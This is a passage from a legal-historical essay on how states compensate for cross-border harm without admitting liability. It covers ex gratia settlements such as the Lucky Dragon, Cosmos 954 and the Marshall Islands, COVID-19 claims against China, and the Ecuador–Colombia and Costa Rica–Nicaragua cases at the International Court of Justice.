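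In return Japan accepted the money "in full settlement of any and all claims". The settlement covered all six 1954 tests in the Marshall Islands, not just the harm to the Lucky Dragon. It applied to the claims of Japanese citizens and companies as well as those of the state, and it protected American contractors and citizens as well as the American government. The notes contained no time limit and no exception for illnesses that had not yet appeared, although radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. Earlier in the talks Okazaki had planned to add that Japan would not settle on the same basis if future tests did similar damage, but the final Japanese note contained no such reservation.

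The Japanese government alone decided who received the money. It gave about three-quarters to the tuna industry, $108,000 to the port city and hospitals that had looked after the crew, and $151,000 to the boat's owner and crew. The fishermen received an average of about $5,500 each. Naitō (2023) calculates in *Bikini hibaku sen'in soshō to kaiyō osen* that about 80 million of the 720 million yen was paid for death and injury, nearly all of it for the Lucky Dragon.

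Other crews got almost nothing for their exposure. Hashimoto (2024) says in *We demand truth about Bikini incident and relief to the victims* that about 1,000 boats had to dump their catch and that more than 10,000 of their crew members never had a health check. Hashimoto campaigns for these men and accuses the Japanese government of a cover-up. Officials announced the end of radiation testing on tuna only days before the settlement, which at least shows how much they wanted the matter closed.

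In 2014 the health ministry released records of radiation on other boats, and two years later a group of former fishermen and relatives sued Japan, because it had given up their claims against the United States. The Takamatsu High Court rejected their appeal in December 2019. According to UPI (2019), the court found that officials had not intentionally withheld vital health information and that a 20-year time limit had expired. Hashimoto reports that the judges did accept that crews other than the Lucky Dragon's had been exposed, but left any help for them to parliament and the government. The fishermen have since brought new cases, one under the article of Japan's constitution that requires compensation for private property taken for public use.

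The deal was better for Japan as a whole than the drop from $7 million to $2 million suggests. The payment was two and a half times the direct damage, and a tribunal following the Trail smelter award would probably have rejected the loss from depressed tuna prices as too remote. Japan also had no obvious tribunal to go to, because it did not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice until 1958, and the United States had reserved the right to decide for itself which disputes were domestic and therefore outside the Court's jurisdiction. The United States could cover much of the indirect loss without conceding that anyone was entitled to it by calling the payment ex gratia.

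### Palomares, Cosmos 954 and Iran Air 655

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. Three bombs fell on land, and the conventional explosives in two of them exploded, scattering plutonium over several hundred acres. The United States agreed to find and remove the radioactive material and to pay compensation. It shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to South Carolina and settled about 500 claims from local people for roughly $700,000 in total.

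Palomares is the least typical of these cases, because the United States openly took on the clean-up and dealt with residents individually instead of paying Spain for a general release. The clean-up was incomplete, and in 2015 the two governments signed a non-binding statement of intent on removing more of the contaminated soil.

The Cosmos 954 case is more surprising, because the Soviet Union had already accepted strict liability in a 1972 treaty on damage from space objects, which Canada had also joined. Cosmos 954 was a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. On 24 January 1978 it fell on north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris, some of it lethal, over a vast, thinly populated area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, leaving out administrative and similar costs. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay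 C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters", without admitting liability.

The treaty strengthened Canada's position but did not guarantee it full payment. It defined damage as death, injury or harm to property, so the Soviet Union could argue that the cost of looking for debris did not count. Canada could have asked for a claims commission after a year of failed negotiation, but the commission could only have made a recommendation unless both governments had agreed to be bound by its decision. Getting half the claim from a Cold War opponent was probably a reasonable result. Van Dyke treats the case as support for strict liability but concedes that the rule it stands for is "a bit ambiguous".

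Iran Air Flight 655 differs from the other cases because the affected state had already gone to court. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter. Within days President Reagan offered ex gratia compensation to the families, but Iran wanted a ruling on responsibility. In May 1989 it took the case to the International Court of Justice and asked the judges to set the amount of compensation later.

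The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, but the governments settled in February 1996, before any hearing on that question. The United States expressed deep regret and paid $61.8 million ex gratia for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was part of a $131.8 million package, and the rest settled unrelated banking disputes. Iran dropped its case after seven years of litigation, which had produced no finding of fault but probably helped bring about the payment.

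### The Marshall Islands

The people of Rongelap Atoll were exposed to the same fallout as the Lucky Dragon's crew, but they waited far longer for money. The United States administered their islands for the United Nations, so the government testing the bombs was also responsible for protecting them. It took two to three days to evacuate them. A lawsuit in an American court failed for lack of jurisdiction, and Congress did not approve a payment until 1964, when it granted about $0.9 million for 82 people on what officials called humanitarian principles. Japan's fishermen had waited only ten months because the United States needed Japan's goodwill, while the islanders had no government of their own that could make a claim.

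They got one in 1986, when the trusteeship ended under an agreement called the Compact of Free Association. In it the United States "accepts the responsibility for compensation owing" for damage from the tests, the most generous wording of the five cases. In a related agreement, the Marshall Islands accepted a $150 million trust fund in full settlement of all claims, "past, present and future". *Addressing the challenges and barriers* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on the islands' nuclear legacy, sets out the terms.

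A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the islands then assessed the damage and awarded more than $2.3 billion, about fifteen times the original fund. The tribunal ran out of money in 2009. By then, about $23 million in awards for personal injury and $2.2 billion for property (land) were still unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*.

The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask for more compensation if newly discovered damage made the settlement "manifestly inadequate", but it did not commit Congress to provide any. The Marshall Islands petitioned Congress in 2000. The State Department concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the agreed criteria, and by 2024 Congress had not acted on it.

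The agreement also barred American courts from hearing the claims. Lawyers for the islanders argued that the US constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The Japanese fishermen now make a similar argument against their own government. The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court* quotes the federal government's brief, which relied on the full settlement and the bar on lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2010.

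Estimates of what the United States has spent vary with what they include. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported $531 million for compensation and assistance between 1958 and 2004. In 2024 American diplomats put the total at more than $600 million, according to Just Security's *A Human Rights Approach to Nuclear Regimes*, and OHCHR cites an American estimate of $850 million. These totals include health care, resettlement and clean-up, so they cannot be compared directly with the tribunal's awards. In October 2026 the islands' delegation complained to the UN Human Rights Council that those responsible kept telling them the matter was settled, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The United States had left the Council and took no part in the discussion.

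| Case | Sum sought | Sum paid | Delay | Who received it | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon | About $7.1 million (estimate of damage) | $2 million | 10 months | The Japanese government, to distribute | All claims by Japan and its people over the 1954 tests |
| Palomares | No single demand | About $700,000, plus a clean-up | Claim by claim, from 1966 | Local residents | Each resident's own claim |
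| Cosmos 954 | About C$6 million | C$3 million | 3 years 2 months | The Canadian government | All matters connected with the satellite's fall |
| Iran Air 655 | Left to the Court to fix | $61.8 million for the Iranian victims | 7 years 7 months | The victims' families | Iran's case before the Court |
| Marshall Islands | $2.3 billion (awarded after the settlement) | $150 million fund | 28 years after the last test | Claimants, through a tribunal | All claims, past and future, and access to American courts |

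### Why both governments accept the bargain

A government that pays ex gratia avoids both a finding of fault and a precedent for the next claimant. It may also be protecting the activity that caused the harm. Doeker and Gehring point out in *Private or International Liability for Transnational Environmental Damage* that a claim based on breach treats the harmful activity as unlawful, so the state would have to stop it. States want to avoid this when they consider the activity necessary or profitable. The United States meant to go on testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific, and Okazaki hoped to settle before the tests resumed. If the Americans had admitted in January 1955 that the tests broke international law, they would have found it very awkward to hold another series.

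The claimant gets money without having to prove breach or causation. Japan never had to show which test had contaminated which tuna, or whether radiation or public alarm had pushed down the price. It could also keep its own view of the law, and Nakagawa's ministry went on believing that the United States was liable. Nothing in the notes contradicted that. Two governments that disagree about liability can often agree only on wording that each can read in its own way, which is why it mattered so much to Tokyo that the phrase "ex gratia" stayed in Latin.

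These negotiated payments came faster than the Trail arbitration award, though not always by much. Japan was paid within a year, Canada after three years and Iran after more than seven. The Trail arbitrators made their first award about eleven years after the United States raised the smelter with Canada. Settling quickly is also risky when the harm develops slowly. Japan signed away the claims of 10,000 fishermen in January 1955, when nobody could have known what would happen to their health.

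These payments tend to be low compared with the loss, though the one for the Lucky Dragon exceeded what the law would have provided. A more consistent drawback is that nobody decides the legal question. When Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, they had no ruling from the 1954 Lucky Dragon dispute to rely on. Their own cases produced no ruling on the tests either, because France promised to stop testing in the atmosphere and the Court closed both cases.

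The other drawback is that recipients depend on the payer's goodwill. Once the money has run out, people who need more can only ask for it. The Marshall Islands agreed new economic aid with the United States from 2024, including $5 million for a museum and research facility and $10 million to make documents on the tests easier to obtain. Under the agreement, the American government may attach "any terms and conditions" to this assistance. The United States did accept responsibility in the compact, but this did not help the islanders much because it came with a capped fund and a waiver. They would have been better off if the United States had denied liability and provided a fund large enough to pay the awards.

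### Whether such payments make law

A state that repeatedly pays for damage abroad may be showing that it feels obliged to, even if it does not admit liability. Van Dyke reads the nuclear cases this way and concludes that countries accept strict liability for nuclear harm. The international lawyers Johan Lammers and Nathalie Horbach disagree about ex gratia payments in general. Lammers regards them as weak precedent, while Horbach thinks a steady pattern of them may signal an emerging rule.

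Horbach's position is partly persuasive, because governments rarely say that they are paying out of legal duty. If payments counted only when the payer admitted owing them, states could pay for centuries without a rule ever forming. A government's claim that it paid only out of kindness also seems artificial when it has expressed regret, calculated the damage, paid "compensation" and obtained a release from all claims. A government that was certain it owed nothing would not usually ask for a release.

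But payers do ask for a release when they are unsure whether they are liable, or when they want to avoid an argument. A release therefore shows that the payer saw a risk of liability, not that it believed it had a duty to pay. Customary law depends on belief in a duty, including when lawyers try to draw a rule from governments' silence after Chernobyl. The negotiating record of 1954 does not support Van Dyke here. American officials insisted on keeping liability out of the text so that the payment would not become a precedent. The Japanese government believed that the United States was liable, but its reason was that the United States had been careless, so neither government was endorsing strict liability.

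The pattern also rests on only five payments. The United States made four of them, so they may reflect American policy more than general state practice. The Soviet Union made the fifth under a treaty that already imposed strict liability, so it is poor evidence of an unwritten rule. Five years later, the Soviet Union paid its neighbours nothing for Chernobyl. Doeker and Gehring observe that states compensate for cross-border environmental damage very rarely, and normally under a treaty or ex gratia. They doubt that a few isolated cases, decided in particular political circumstances, can support a general rule of strict liability.

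The five payments probably support only a narrow rule, if any. In each case the paying state's own bombs, warship or satellite caused the damage. None of these governments paid for the conduct of a private company that it had failed to supervise, which was the situation at Schweizerhalle and Baia Mare. Lammers's position is therefore stronger for now, at least for damage by private operators.

### The climate loss and damage fund

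Climate negotiators have created a permanent fund that also keeps payment separate from liability. Poorer countries have long wanted help with "loss and damage", the harm that climate change does despite efforts to adapt. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". They agreed in November 2022 to create the fund and approved its rules a year later in Dubai. The Dubai decision describes the arrangement as based on cooperation and again excludes liability and compensation.

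According to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025), large emitters in both rich and developing countries saw climate damage as a necessary consequence of industrial growth, and for decades they tried to keep the question of who should pay in negotiations and out of the courts. The article argues that uncertainty about the general law strengthened their bargaining position, because countries consider what a court might order if talks fail. On that view, the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion should improve the terms poorer countries can obtain, even if none of them sues.

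These countries have kept the option of suing, which is the fund's main improvement on the Lucky Dragon settlement. The exclusion of liability means the fund's existence cannot serve as an admission, but a country that takes its money does not have to release anyone from a claim. Some island states, including Nauru and Tuvalu, had declared when they joined the Paris Agreement that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility.

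The fund has the same weakness as the older payments, because each government decides what to give. By the end of 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million but had not yet handed over all of it. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino have estimated that developing countries' losses could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, left the fund's board in March 2025. At the end of that year, three years after governments agreed to create it, the fund had not yet paid for any climate damage. It had opened its first call for proposals in November, with $250 million available in grants of $5 million to $20 million, and planned to start approving them in mid-2026.

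## COVID-19: demands for compensation from China and no claim between states

COVID-19 did far more damage across borders than any of the accidents described so far. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. In *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), the American law professor Russell Miller cites estimates of 16.3 to 28.4 million deaths and puts the economic cost at many trillions of dollars. Unlike climate change, which has many source states, the pandemic seemed to have only one. Within four months, politicians were talking about making China pay, but no national government has made an interstate claim.

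### The sums that people named

The German tabloid Bild drew up the most detailed bill, a €149 billion invoice to China that it published in April 2020. The Express Tribune's *China owes Germany $162 billion in 'coronavirus damages'* lists some of the items, including €27 billion for lost tourism, €50 billion for small businesses and €1 million an hour for the airline Lufthansa. Beijing replied that Bild's attitude stoked xenophobia, according to DW's *German tabloid Bild demands China pay billions in coronavirus damages* (2020). The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, estimated the G7 countries' losses at £3.2 trillion.

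The German government had no part in Bild's invoice, but later that month a reporter at the White House asked President Donald Trump about Germany's plan to bill China for €130 billion, a figure that was probably Bild's total in pounds. Trump answered that the United States could do "something much easier than that" and had not yet determined the final amount, Yahoo News reported. He never announced an amount as president. In June 2021, out of office, he called on all nations to bill China for at least $10 trillion and to cancel their debts to it as a down payment, according to Fox 5 NY's *Trump demands 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, debt cancellation* (2021). That was about two-thirds of China's GDP in 2020. The United States did not make a claim after he returned to the presidency in 2025.

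China first responded to Trump's threat to seek damages by saying that the United States should look to its own problems, according to Courthouse News' *China Furious as Trump Threatens to Seek Damages for Virus* (2020). Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, had already asked whether anyone had demanded compensation from the United States for the H1N1 influenza of 2009, for AIDS or for the financial crisis of 2008. Nobody had, and an American win in a case against China would have made such demands easier.

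### The legal case against China

The simpler of the two main arguments was that China had warned other countries too late. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international health emergency, and then to keep supplying accurate and sufficiently detailed information. Wuhan's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no sequence became public until 11 January, and officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. In the meantime, police had reprimanded a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

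The other argument relied on the no-harm rule. Miller argues that the rule covers health and economic damage as well as pollution, and that bad regulation in China may have breached it. He thinks a tribunal would not need to settle where the virus came from, because either origin he considers would involve a regulatory failure like Canada's at Trail. China would have failed to control the wildlife trade if the virus jumped to humans from wild animals sold for food, or failed to secure a dangerous laboratory if it escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied coronaviruses.

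This argument is hasty, because a government that cannot say whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory cannot show that better inspection of either would have stopped it. Miller also lists H1N1 in 2009 among the crises that China's food market produced, although that pandemic began in North America. And he suggests that a laboratory leak might fall under a regime close to strict liability, but the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, which he cites, require only due diligence.

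The late-warning argument avoids the question of origin, but it also has a problem with causation. Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases if it had imposed its controls a week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. But failing to lock down a city is a different breach from failing to inform the WHO. An independent panel that reviewed the international response concluded in May 2021 that the Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also called February a lost month, because many governments did little in response to the WHO's alarm. China could argue that those governments would not have used an extra week any better.

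### Evidence, courts and money

Most of the evidence about the origin of COVID-19 is in China, whereas the Trail arbitrators had years of readings from instruments that both governments had approved. The WHO's advisory group on the origins of the virus reported in June 2025 that China had still not supplied many early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at its laboratories. The group thought the available evidence favoured an animal source but did not rule out a laboratory leak. A claimant could rely on inference, as Britain did over the Corfu Channel, but the inference would have to leave no room for reasonable doubt, which would be very hard while both explanations remain open.

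China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the Health Regulations provide for arbitration only between governments that have agreed to it. In April 2020 the lawyer Peter Tzeng pointed out that a state might instead use Article 75 of the WHO's constitution, which sends unsettled disputes about that constitution to the Court. China is a WHO member. The claimant would have had to argue that late notification breached the constitution, whose reporting duties are vaguer than those in the Regulations. The Court had also refused to hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda under the same article in 2006, because Congo had not shown a dispute that came within it. A claim was unlikely to succeed, but no government tried to bring one. The lack of a court therefore explains the absence of claims between states a little less well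 here than it did after Chernobyl.

China would also have blamed the affected governments for their own losses. New Zealand, which closed its border early, had recorded about 50 deaths by the end of 2021. The United States had recorded more than 800,000, or roughly 250 times as many per head. Geography explains some of that gap, but a tribunal could hardly have held China responsible for all of it. Miller accepts this and would reduce any award to allow for mismanagement elsewhere. He notes that the Trail arbitrators took account of farmers who had failed to limit their losses.

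Much of the economic loss came from lockdowns and closed borders. These were precautionary costs like those of 1986, but far larger. Miller asks whether compensation should extend to stimulus programmes, broken supply chains and even inflation, and leaves the answer to a future tribunal. He thinks an award should not cripple China, and should be lower because a pandemic can start in any country. A modest award on those lines is conceivable, but it would have been a small fraction of the trillions politicians had named. A government that accepted it would have had to explain to its voters why China owed so little.

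### What Australia's request cost

In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the outbreak, but Australia did not ask for compensation. Within days the Chinese ambassador, Cheng Jingye, suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley. It later restricted imports of Australian wine, coal, timber and lobster.

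China gave ordinary trade reasons for these measures, and its barley investigation dated from 2018, when relations were already poor because Australia had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. The call for an inquiry was therefore not the only cause, but it was on a list of 14 grievances that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists in November 2020.

The damage was smaller than Australians had feared. The treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said in 2021 that annual exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion, while sales of the same goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Some industries, such as wine, found it much harder to replace the Chinese market. China removed most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

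On 19 May 2020, the day the barley duties took effect, the WHO's member states agreed by consensus to an impartial evaluation of the international response. More than 130 countries sponsored the resolution, and China joined the consensus. The other sponsors did not suffer as Australia had, which suggests that Australia suffered because it had called for an inquiry first and almost alone. A government that claimed compensation would have been just as exposed, and would have been making a much more serious accusation.

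### Missouri's lawsuit

Private plaintiffs and American states have filed almost 30 COVID lawsuits against China and Chinese bodies in US courts since 2020, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). Missouri's has advanced the furthest. Like Oregon after Chernobyl, Missouri is not a state in international law, so its case is a domestic lawsuit and has to overcome state immunity.

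In April 2020, Missouri sued nine defendants, including the Chinese state, the Communist Party, the governments of Hubei and Wuhan, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *State of Missouri ex rel. Schmitt v. People's Republic of China* (U.S. District Court, E.D. Missouri, 2022) records four claims, for public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activities, allowing the virus to spread, and hoarding protective equipment such as masks. No defendant appeared in court, but Judge Stephen Limbaugh dismissed the whole case in July 2022 because he lacked jurisdiction under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the American law on suing foreign states.

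In January 2024 a divided appeal court agreed with him about the first three claims but revived the fourth. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity, and the majority thought that hoarding masks could fall within it. The case could therefore go ahead on the hoarding claim, but not on the claims that China had let the virus escape or spread.

Limbaugh entered a default judgment on 7 March 2025. An expert for Missouri estimated the state's lost tax revenue from 2020 to 2051 at more than $8 billion. American antitrust law triples damages, which brought the total to just over $24 billion. An international tribunal would probably have awarded none of this, because the Joint Commission had refused to compensate a county near the Trail smelter for lost taxes and international law does not allow punitive damages.

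The Missouri Attorney General's Office describes the judgment as proof that China "caused and exacerbated the COVID-19 pandemic". The judgment is weak proof of that, because nobody contested Missouri's evidence and the only surviving claim was about masks.

Mississippi won a default judgment of more than $25 billion in November 2025 on a similar theory. Most of that sum came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million hoarded masks, gloves and gowns, although the Immunities Act forbids punitive damages against a foreign state. Mississippi had dropped the Chinese Academy of Sciences from the suit after the academy hired a lawyer and so might have contested the case.

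### Enforcement and the countersuit

Missouri asked the State Department in November 2025 to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, and said it would then start seizing Chinese-owned assets. It will probably find nothing to seize, as Transnational Litigation Blog explains. The property must belong to the defendants, which excludes farmland that other Chinese companies own. The Chinese state's property is immune unless it was used for the commercial activity behind the claim, so Missouri could take China's US Treasury bonds only if China had used them to hoard masks.

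The threat may still have had some effect. On 31 August 2026, after more than six years of silence, the Hubei government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the Missouri court to set the judgment aside. Their lawyers, from the American firm White & Case, argued that the judge had no power to hear the case and that Missouri had not shown that any defendant broke a contract to ship equipment to the United States. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reported these details.

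In April 2025 the Wuhan government, the academy and the virology institute sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court, demanding an apology and 356.44 billion yuan, now about $53 billion. The court has accepted the case, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* argues that the claim is probably not allowed under China's own immunity law, which requires the harmful act to have taken place in China, but that this is unlikely to stop the judges.

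A Chinese judgment against Missouri would be about as hard to collect as Missouri's own, since Missouri probably owns nothing in China. The Chinese judgment could matter if an American court let Missouri take Chinese property. Chinese law lets courts reduce a foreign state's immunity in response to similar treatment abroad, and the United States is internationally responsible for what Missouri does, so American government property in China could then be at risk. If Missouri seized farmland from companies unconnected to the case, China might have a better interstate claim against the United States than the United States ever had over the virus. Hancock (2025), in *China's lawsuit makes Missouri's $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect*, reports that legal experts thought Missouri unlikely to collect anything even before the countersuit became public.

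### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments negotiated a treaty about future pandemics instead. The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks that January, when Trump began withdrawing it from the WHO. The agreement covers prevention, surveillance and the supply of medicines. Drug companies that join its sharing scheme would get access to samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, they would make 20 per cent of their relevant production available to the WHO, at least half of it free. The agreement could not open for signature until governments had adopted an annex detailing the scheme, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

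Nothing in it obliges a state to pay for an outbreak that spreads from its territory. Negotiating drafts contained an article on compensation and liability, but it dealt with people injured by pandemic vaccines. A practical argument for leaving out the source state's liability is that other countries depend on prompt reports, and officials who expect their state to have to pay have a reason to delay them. South Africa reported the omicron variant quickly in November 2021, and within days other governments had banned flights from the region.

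The same argument does not apply to a government that hides an outbreak. The negotiators could have allowed compensation only for late reporting, but they included no such provision. The agreement leaves disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means, with arbitration only for governments that accept it, so a state that withholds information about the next outbreak can also refuse arbitration over it.

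## Cases in which a state did claim: herbicide in Ecuador and a wetland in Costa Rica

Ecuador and Costa Rica each took a neighbour to the International Court of Justice over environmental damage, and each received money. Both neighbours had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by treaty decades earlier, an advantage that the countries blaming China in 2020 lacked.

### Herbicide on the Ecuadorian border

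Most of the world's coca, the plant used to make cocaine, grows in Colombia. From 2000, the Colombian government used aircraft to spray coca fields near the Ecuadorian border with a mixture based on glyphosate, a weedkiller that kills almost any plant. Ecuador's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2008) lists twelve episodes, from October 2000 to January 2007, in which the spray allegedly reached Ecuadorian villages. In early 2001, aircraft sprayed for weeks near the village of San Francisco Dos, and the wind carried the mist over people, crops and animals. Residents developed fevers, intestinal bleeding and skin and eye problems, and at least two people died within days. Ecuador also alleged that some pilots kept spraying as they flew over its territory.

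These claims would have been hard to prove. Colombia would not disclose the exact mixture, and health care in the border region was rudimentary, so there was probably little medical evidence. In its 2012 written reply, Colombia disputed that the mixture was toxic and that it had drifted across the border, and argued that Ecuador had not substantiated its damage. It also examined the Ecuadorian witnesses' accounts of when and where the spraying took place.

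Ecuador tried diplomacy for seven years before it sued. It wanted a 10-kilometre-wide strip along the border where Colombia would not spray, according to WaterWorld's *Ecuador files suit against Colombia over aerial coca fumigation* (2008). The two governments twice set up joint scientific commissions. At times Ecuador thought Colombia had agreed to stop spraying, but Colombia then resumed.

On 1 March 2008, Colombian forces bombed a guerrilla camp inside Ecuador, and Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations. It filed the herbicide case on 31 March, more than a year after the last spraying it listed, so the raid may explain the timing better than the herbicide does. The raid is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a detailed application usually takes longer than a month to prepare. But once relations had broken down, Ecuador had much less to lose by suing. It later brought a separate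 case over the raid before the human rights commission of the Organization of American States (OAS). The OAS's *Report No. 96/13* (2013) records that the commission closed that case two months after the herbicide settlement.

Ecuador relied mainly on the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty whose members accept the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with one another, including disputes about reparation. Colombia had belonged to it since 1968, while Ecuador ratified it only weeks before filing. Ecuador also cited a 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking, which sends unsettled disputes to the Court. Colombia left the pact in November 2012, days after losing a large area of sea to Nicaragua in another case. Its withdrawal did not affect Ecuador's pending claim, but it prevented later claimants from using the pact to sue Colombia.

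### Fifteen million dollars and a no-spray zone

The governments settled on 9 September 2013, shortly before the oral hearings. IPS's *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won’t End Spraying* (2013) gives the terms from a copy of the agreement that the news agency obtained. Colombia was to pay $15 million, which Ecuador would invest in the affected areas. Colombia also had to stop spraying within 10 kilometres of the border for a year. If a joint technical group then found that no spray had reached Ecuador, the zone would shrink to five kilometres, and a year later to two. Colombia had to give ten days' notice of where and when it would spray near the border.

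Colombia and Ecuador described the money differently. The Colombian government called it a "financial contribution" to developing the border areas, according to Colombia Reports. Ecuador's lead lawyer, Paul Reichler, said in Business Wire's *Ecuador Wins Favorable Settlement from Colombia, Terminates Aerial Spraying Case* that Colombia would compensate Ecuador for past harm to people, crops and livestock. The International Court of Justice's order ending the case, *Aerial Herbicide Spraying* (2013), summarises the limits on spraying but mentions neither the payment nor liability. It quotes Ecuador's statement that the agreement "fully and finally resolves" all its claims. As with the payment to Japan in 1955, each government could keep its own view of the law, and the judges never decided whether Colombia had broken it.

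The settlement limited the height and speed of flights, the amount of spray per hectare, and the wind and temperature in which pilots could fly. Ecuador's foreign minister, Ricardo Patiño, argued that no court would have imposed such detailed commitments on a sovereign state. But the Trail smelter arbitrators had written comparable operating rules for a factory, because both governments in that case had asked them to. A judgment for Ecuador would also have clarified other governments' duties regarding pollution that drifts over a border, which a private settlement could not do.

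The border farmers were less pleased. Their federation counted about 15,000 families in the area, which made the payment roughly $1,000 a family. The money was for investment in the area, not for individual losses. Daniel Alarcón, the federation's head, told IPS that the agreement left farmers "high and dry" and that a two-kilometre zone was unfair. The political analyst Laura Gil objected that Ecuadorians now had more protection from Colombian spraying than Colombians did.

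About a year after the settlement, the joint committee agreed that the zone could shrink to five kilometres, according to Colombia Reports' *Colombia can fumigate closer to Ecuador border*. In 2015 Colombia suspended aerial spraying of coca nationwide because of concern that glyphosate might cause cancer.

Some Ecuadorians sued DynCorp, the American company that the US government had hired to do the spraying. They filed the first suit in 2001, seven years before Ecuador filed its own case in The Hague. In 2017 a jury found DynCorp responsible for the pilots it had subcontracted after April 2003, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the farmers. The company settled that July with all of the more than 2,000 plaintiffs. IRAdvocates' *Plan Colombia Litigation Resolved With Settlement* describes the terms as confidential.

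### Canals in a disputed wetland

Costa Rica sued much faster. On 18 October 2010, Nicaragua began dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border. It also sent soldiers into the northern part of Isla Portillos, about three square kilometres of wetland that both countries claimed, and cut a channel through it. Costa Rica, which has no army, applied to the Court a month later. It relied on the Pact of Bogotá and on both countries' declarations accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

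In March 2011 the judges ordered both governments to keep their personnel out of the area, except for Costa Rican environmental staff. Nicaragua dug two more channels there in 2013 and later admitted that this violated the order.

The Court ruled in December 2015 that the wetland belonged to Costa Rica. It found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops there, and owed compensation for the material damage. Costa Rica only had to show that Nicaragua had done the work on Costa Rican land without permission. Under the no-harm rule, it would have had to prove a lack of due diligence. This was not strictly transboundary harm, since the activity and the damage were both in Costa Rica.

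In the same judgment, the judges did consider two claims that activity in one country had harmed the other, and both failed. Costa Rica could not prove that the dredging had harmed its side of the river. Nicaragua had brought its own case in December 2011 over sediment from a road that Costa Rica was building along the bank. The judges found that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it, but they awarded Nicaragua no money because it had not proved significant harm.

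### How the Court valued the wetland

The judges gave the governments a year to agree on compensation for the channels. The governments could not agree, so Costa Rica returned to the Court in January 2017. It asked for about $6.7 million plus interest, while Nicaragua offered no more than $188,504. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) was its first ruling on a claim for compensation for environmental damage.

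Both sides agreed that such damage could be compensated and that Nicaragua had affected 6.19 hectares, but Costa Rica's valuation was at least 80 times Nicaragua's. Costa Rica used what it called an ecosystem services approach, which adds up the value of the benefits a wetland provides, including those that nobody buys or sells. It claimed for the loss of six: timber, other raw materials, clean air and carbon storage, protection from natural hazards, soil, and habitat for wildlife. Where it had no direct price for a benefit, it used one from studies of other ecosystems, some as far away as Thailand and the Philippines. It then added up the losses over a 50-year recovery, discounting future losses at 4 per cent a year.

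The price for carbon storage and clean air shows why the total was so high. Costa Rica valued these services at $14,982 per hectare for the first year. Repeated every year for 50 years at that discount rate, this comes to about $322,000 per hectare. Nicaragua replied that $14,982 was the value of all the carbon stored in a hectare, which could be released only once.

Nicaragua preferred to base the valuation on the cost of protecting an equivalent area until the wetland recovered. Costa Rica paid its own landowners $309 per hectare per year to conserve habitat, so protecting 6.19 hectares would cost about $1,900 a year. Nicaragua calculated a total of $27,034 to $34,987 over 20 to 30 years, using the same discount rate.

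The judges rejected both valuations. They wrote that there was no clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the digging, and that its parts would recover at different speeds, so a single 50-year period was wrong. They also found the $309 figure unsuitable because it compensates landowners for the income they give up, which may be much less than the value of an internationally protected wetland.

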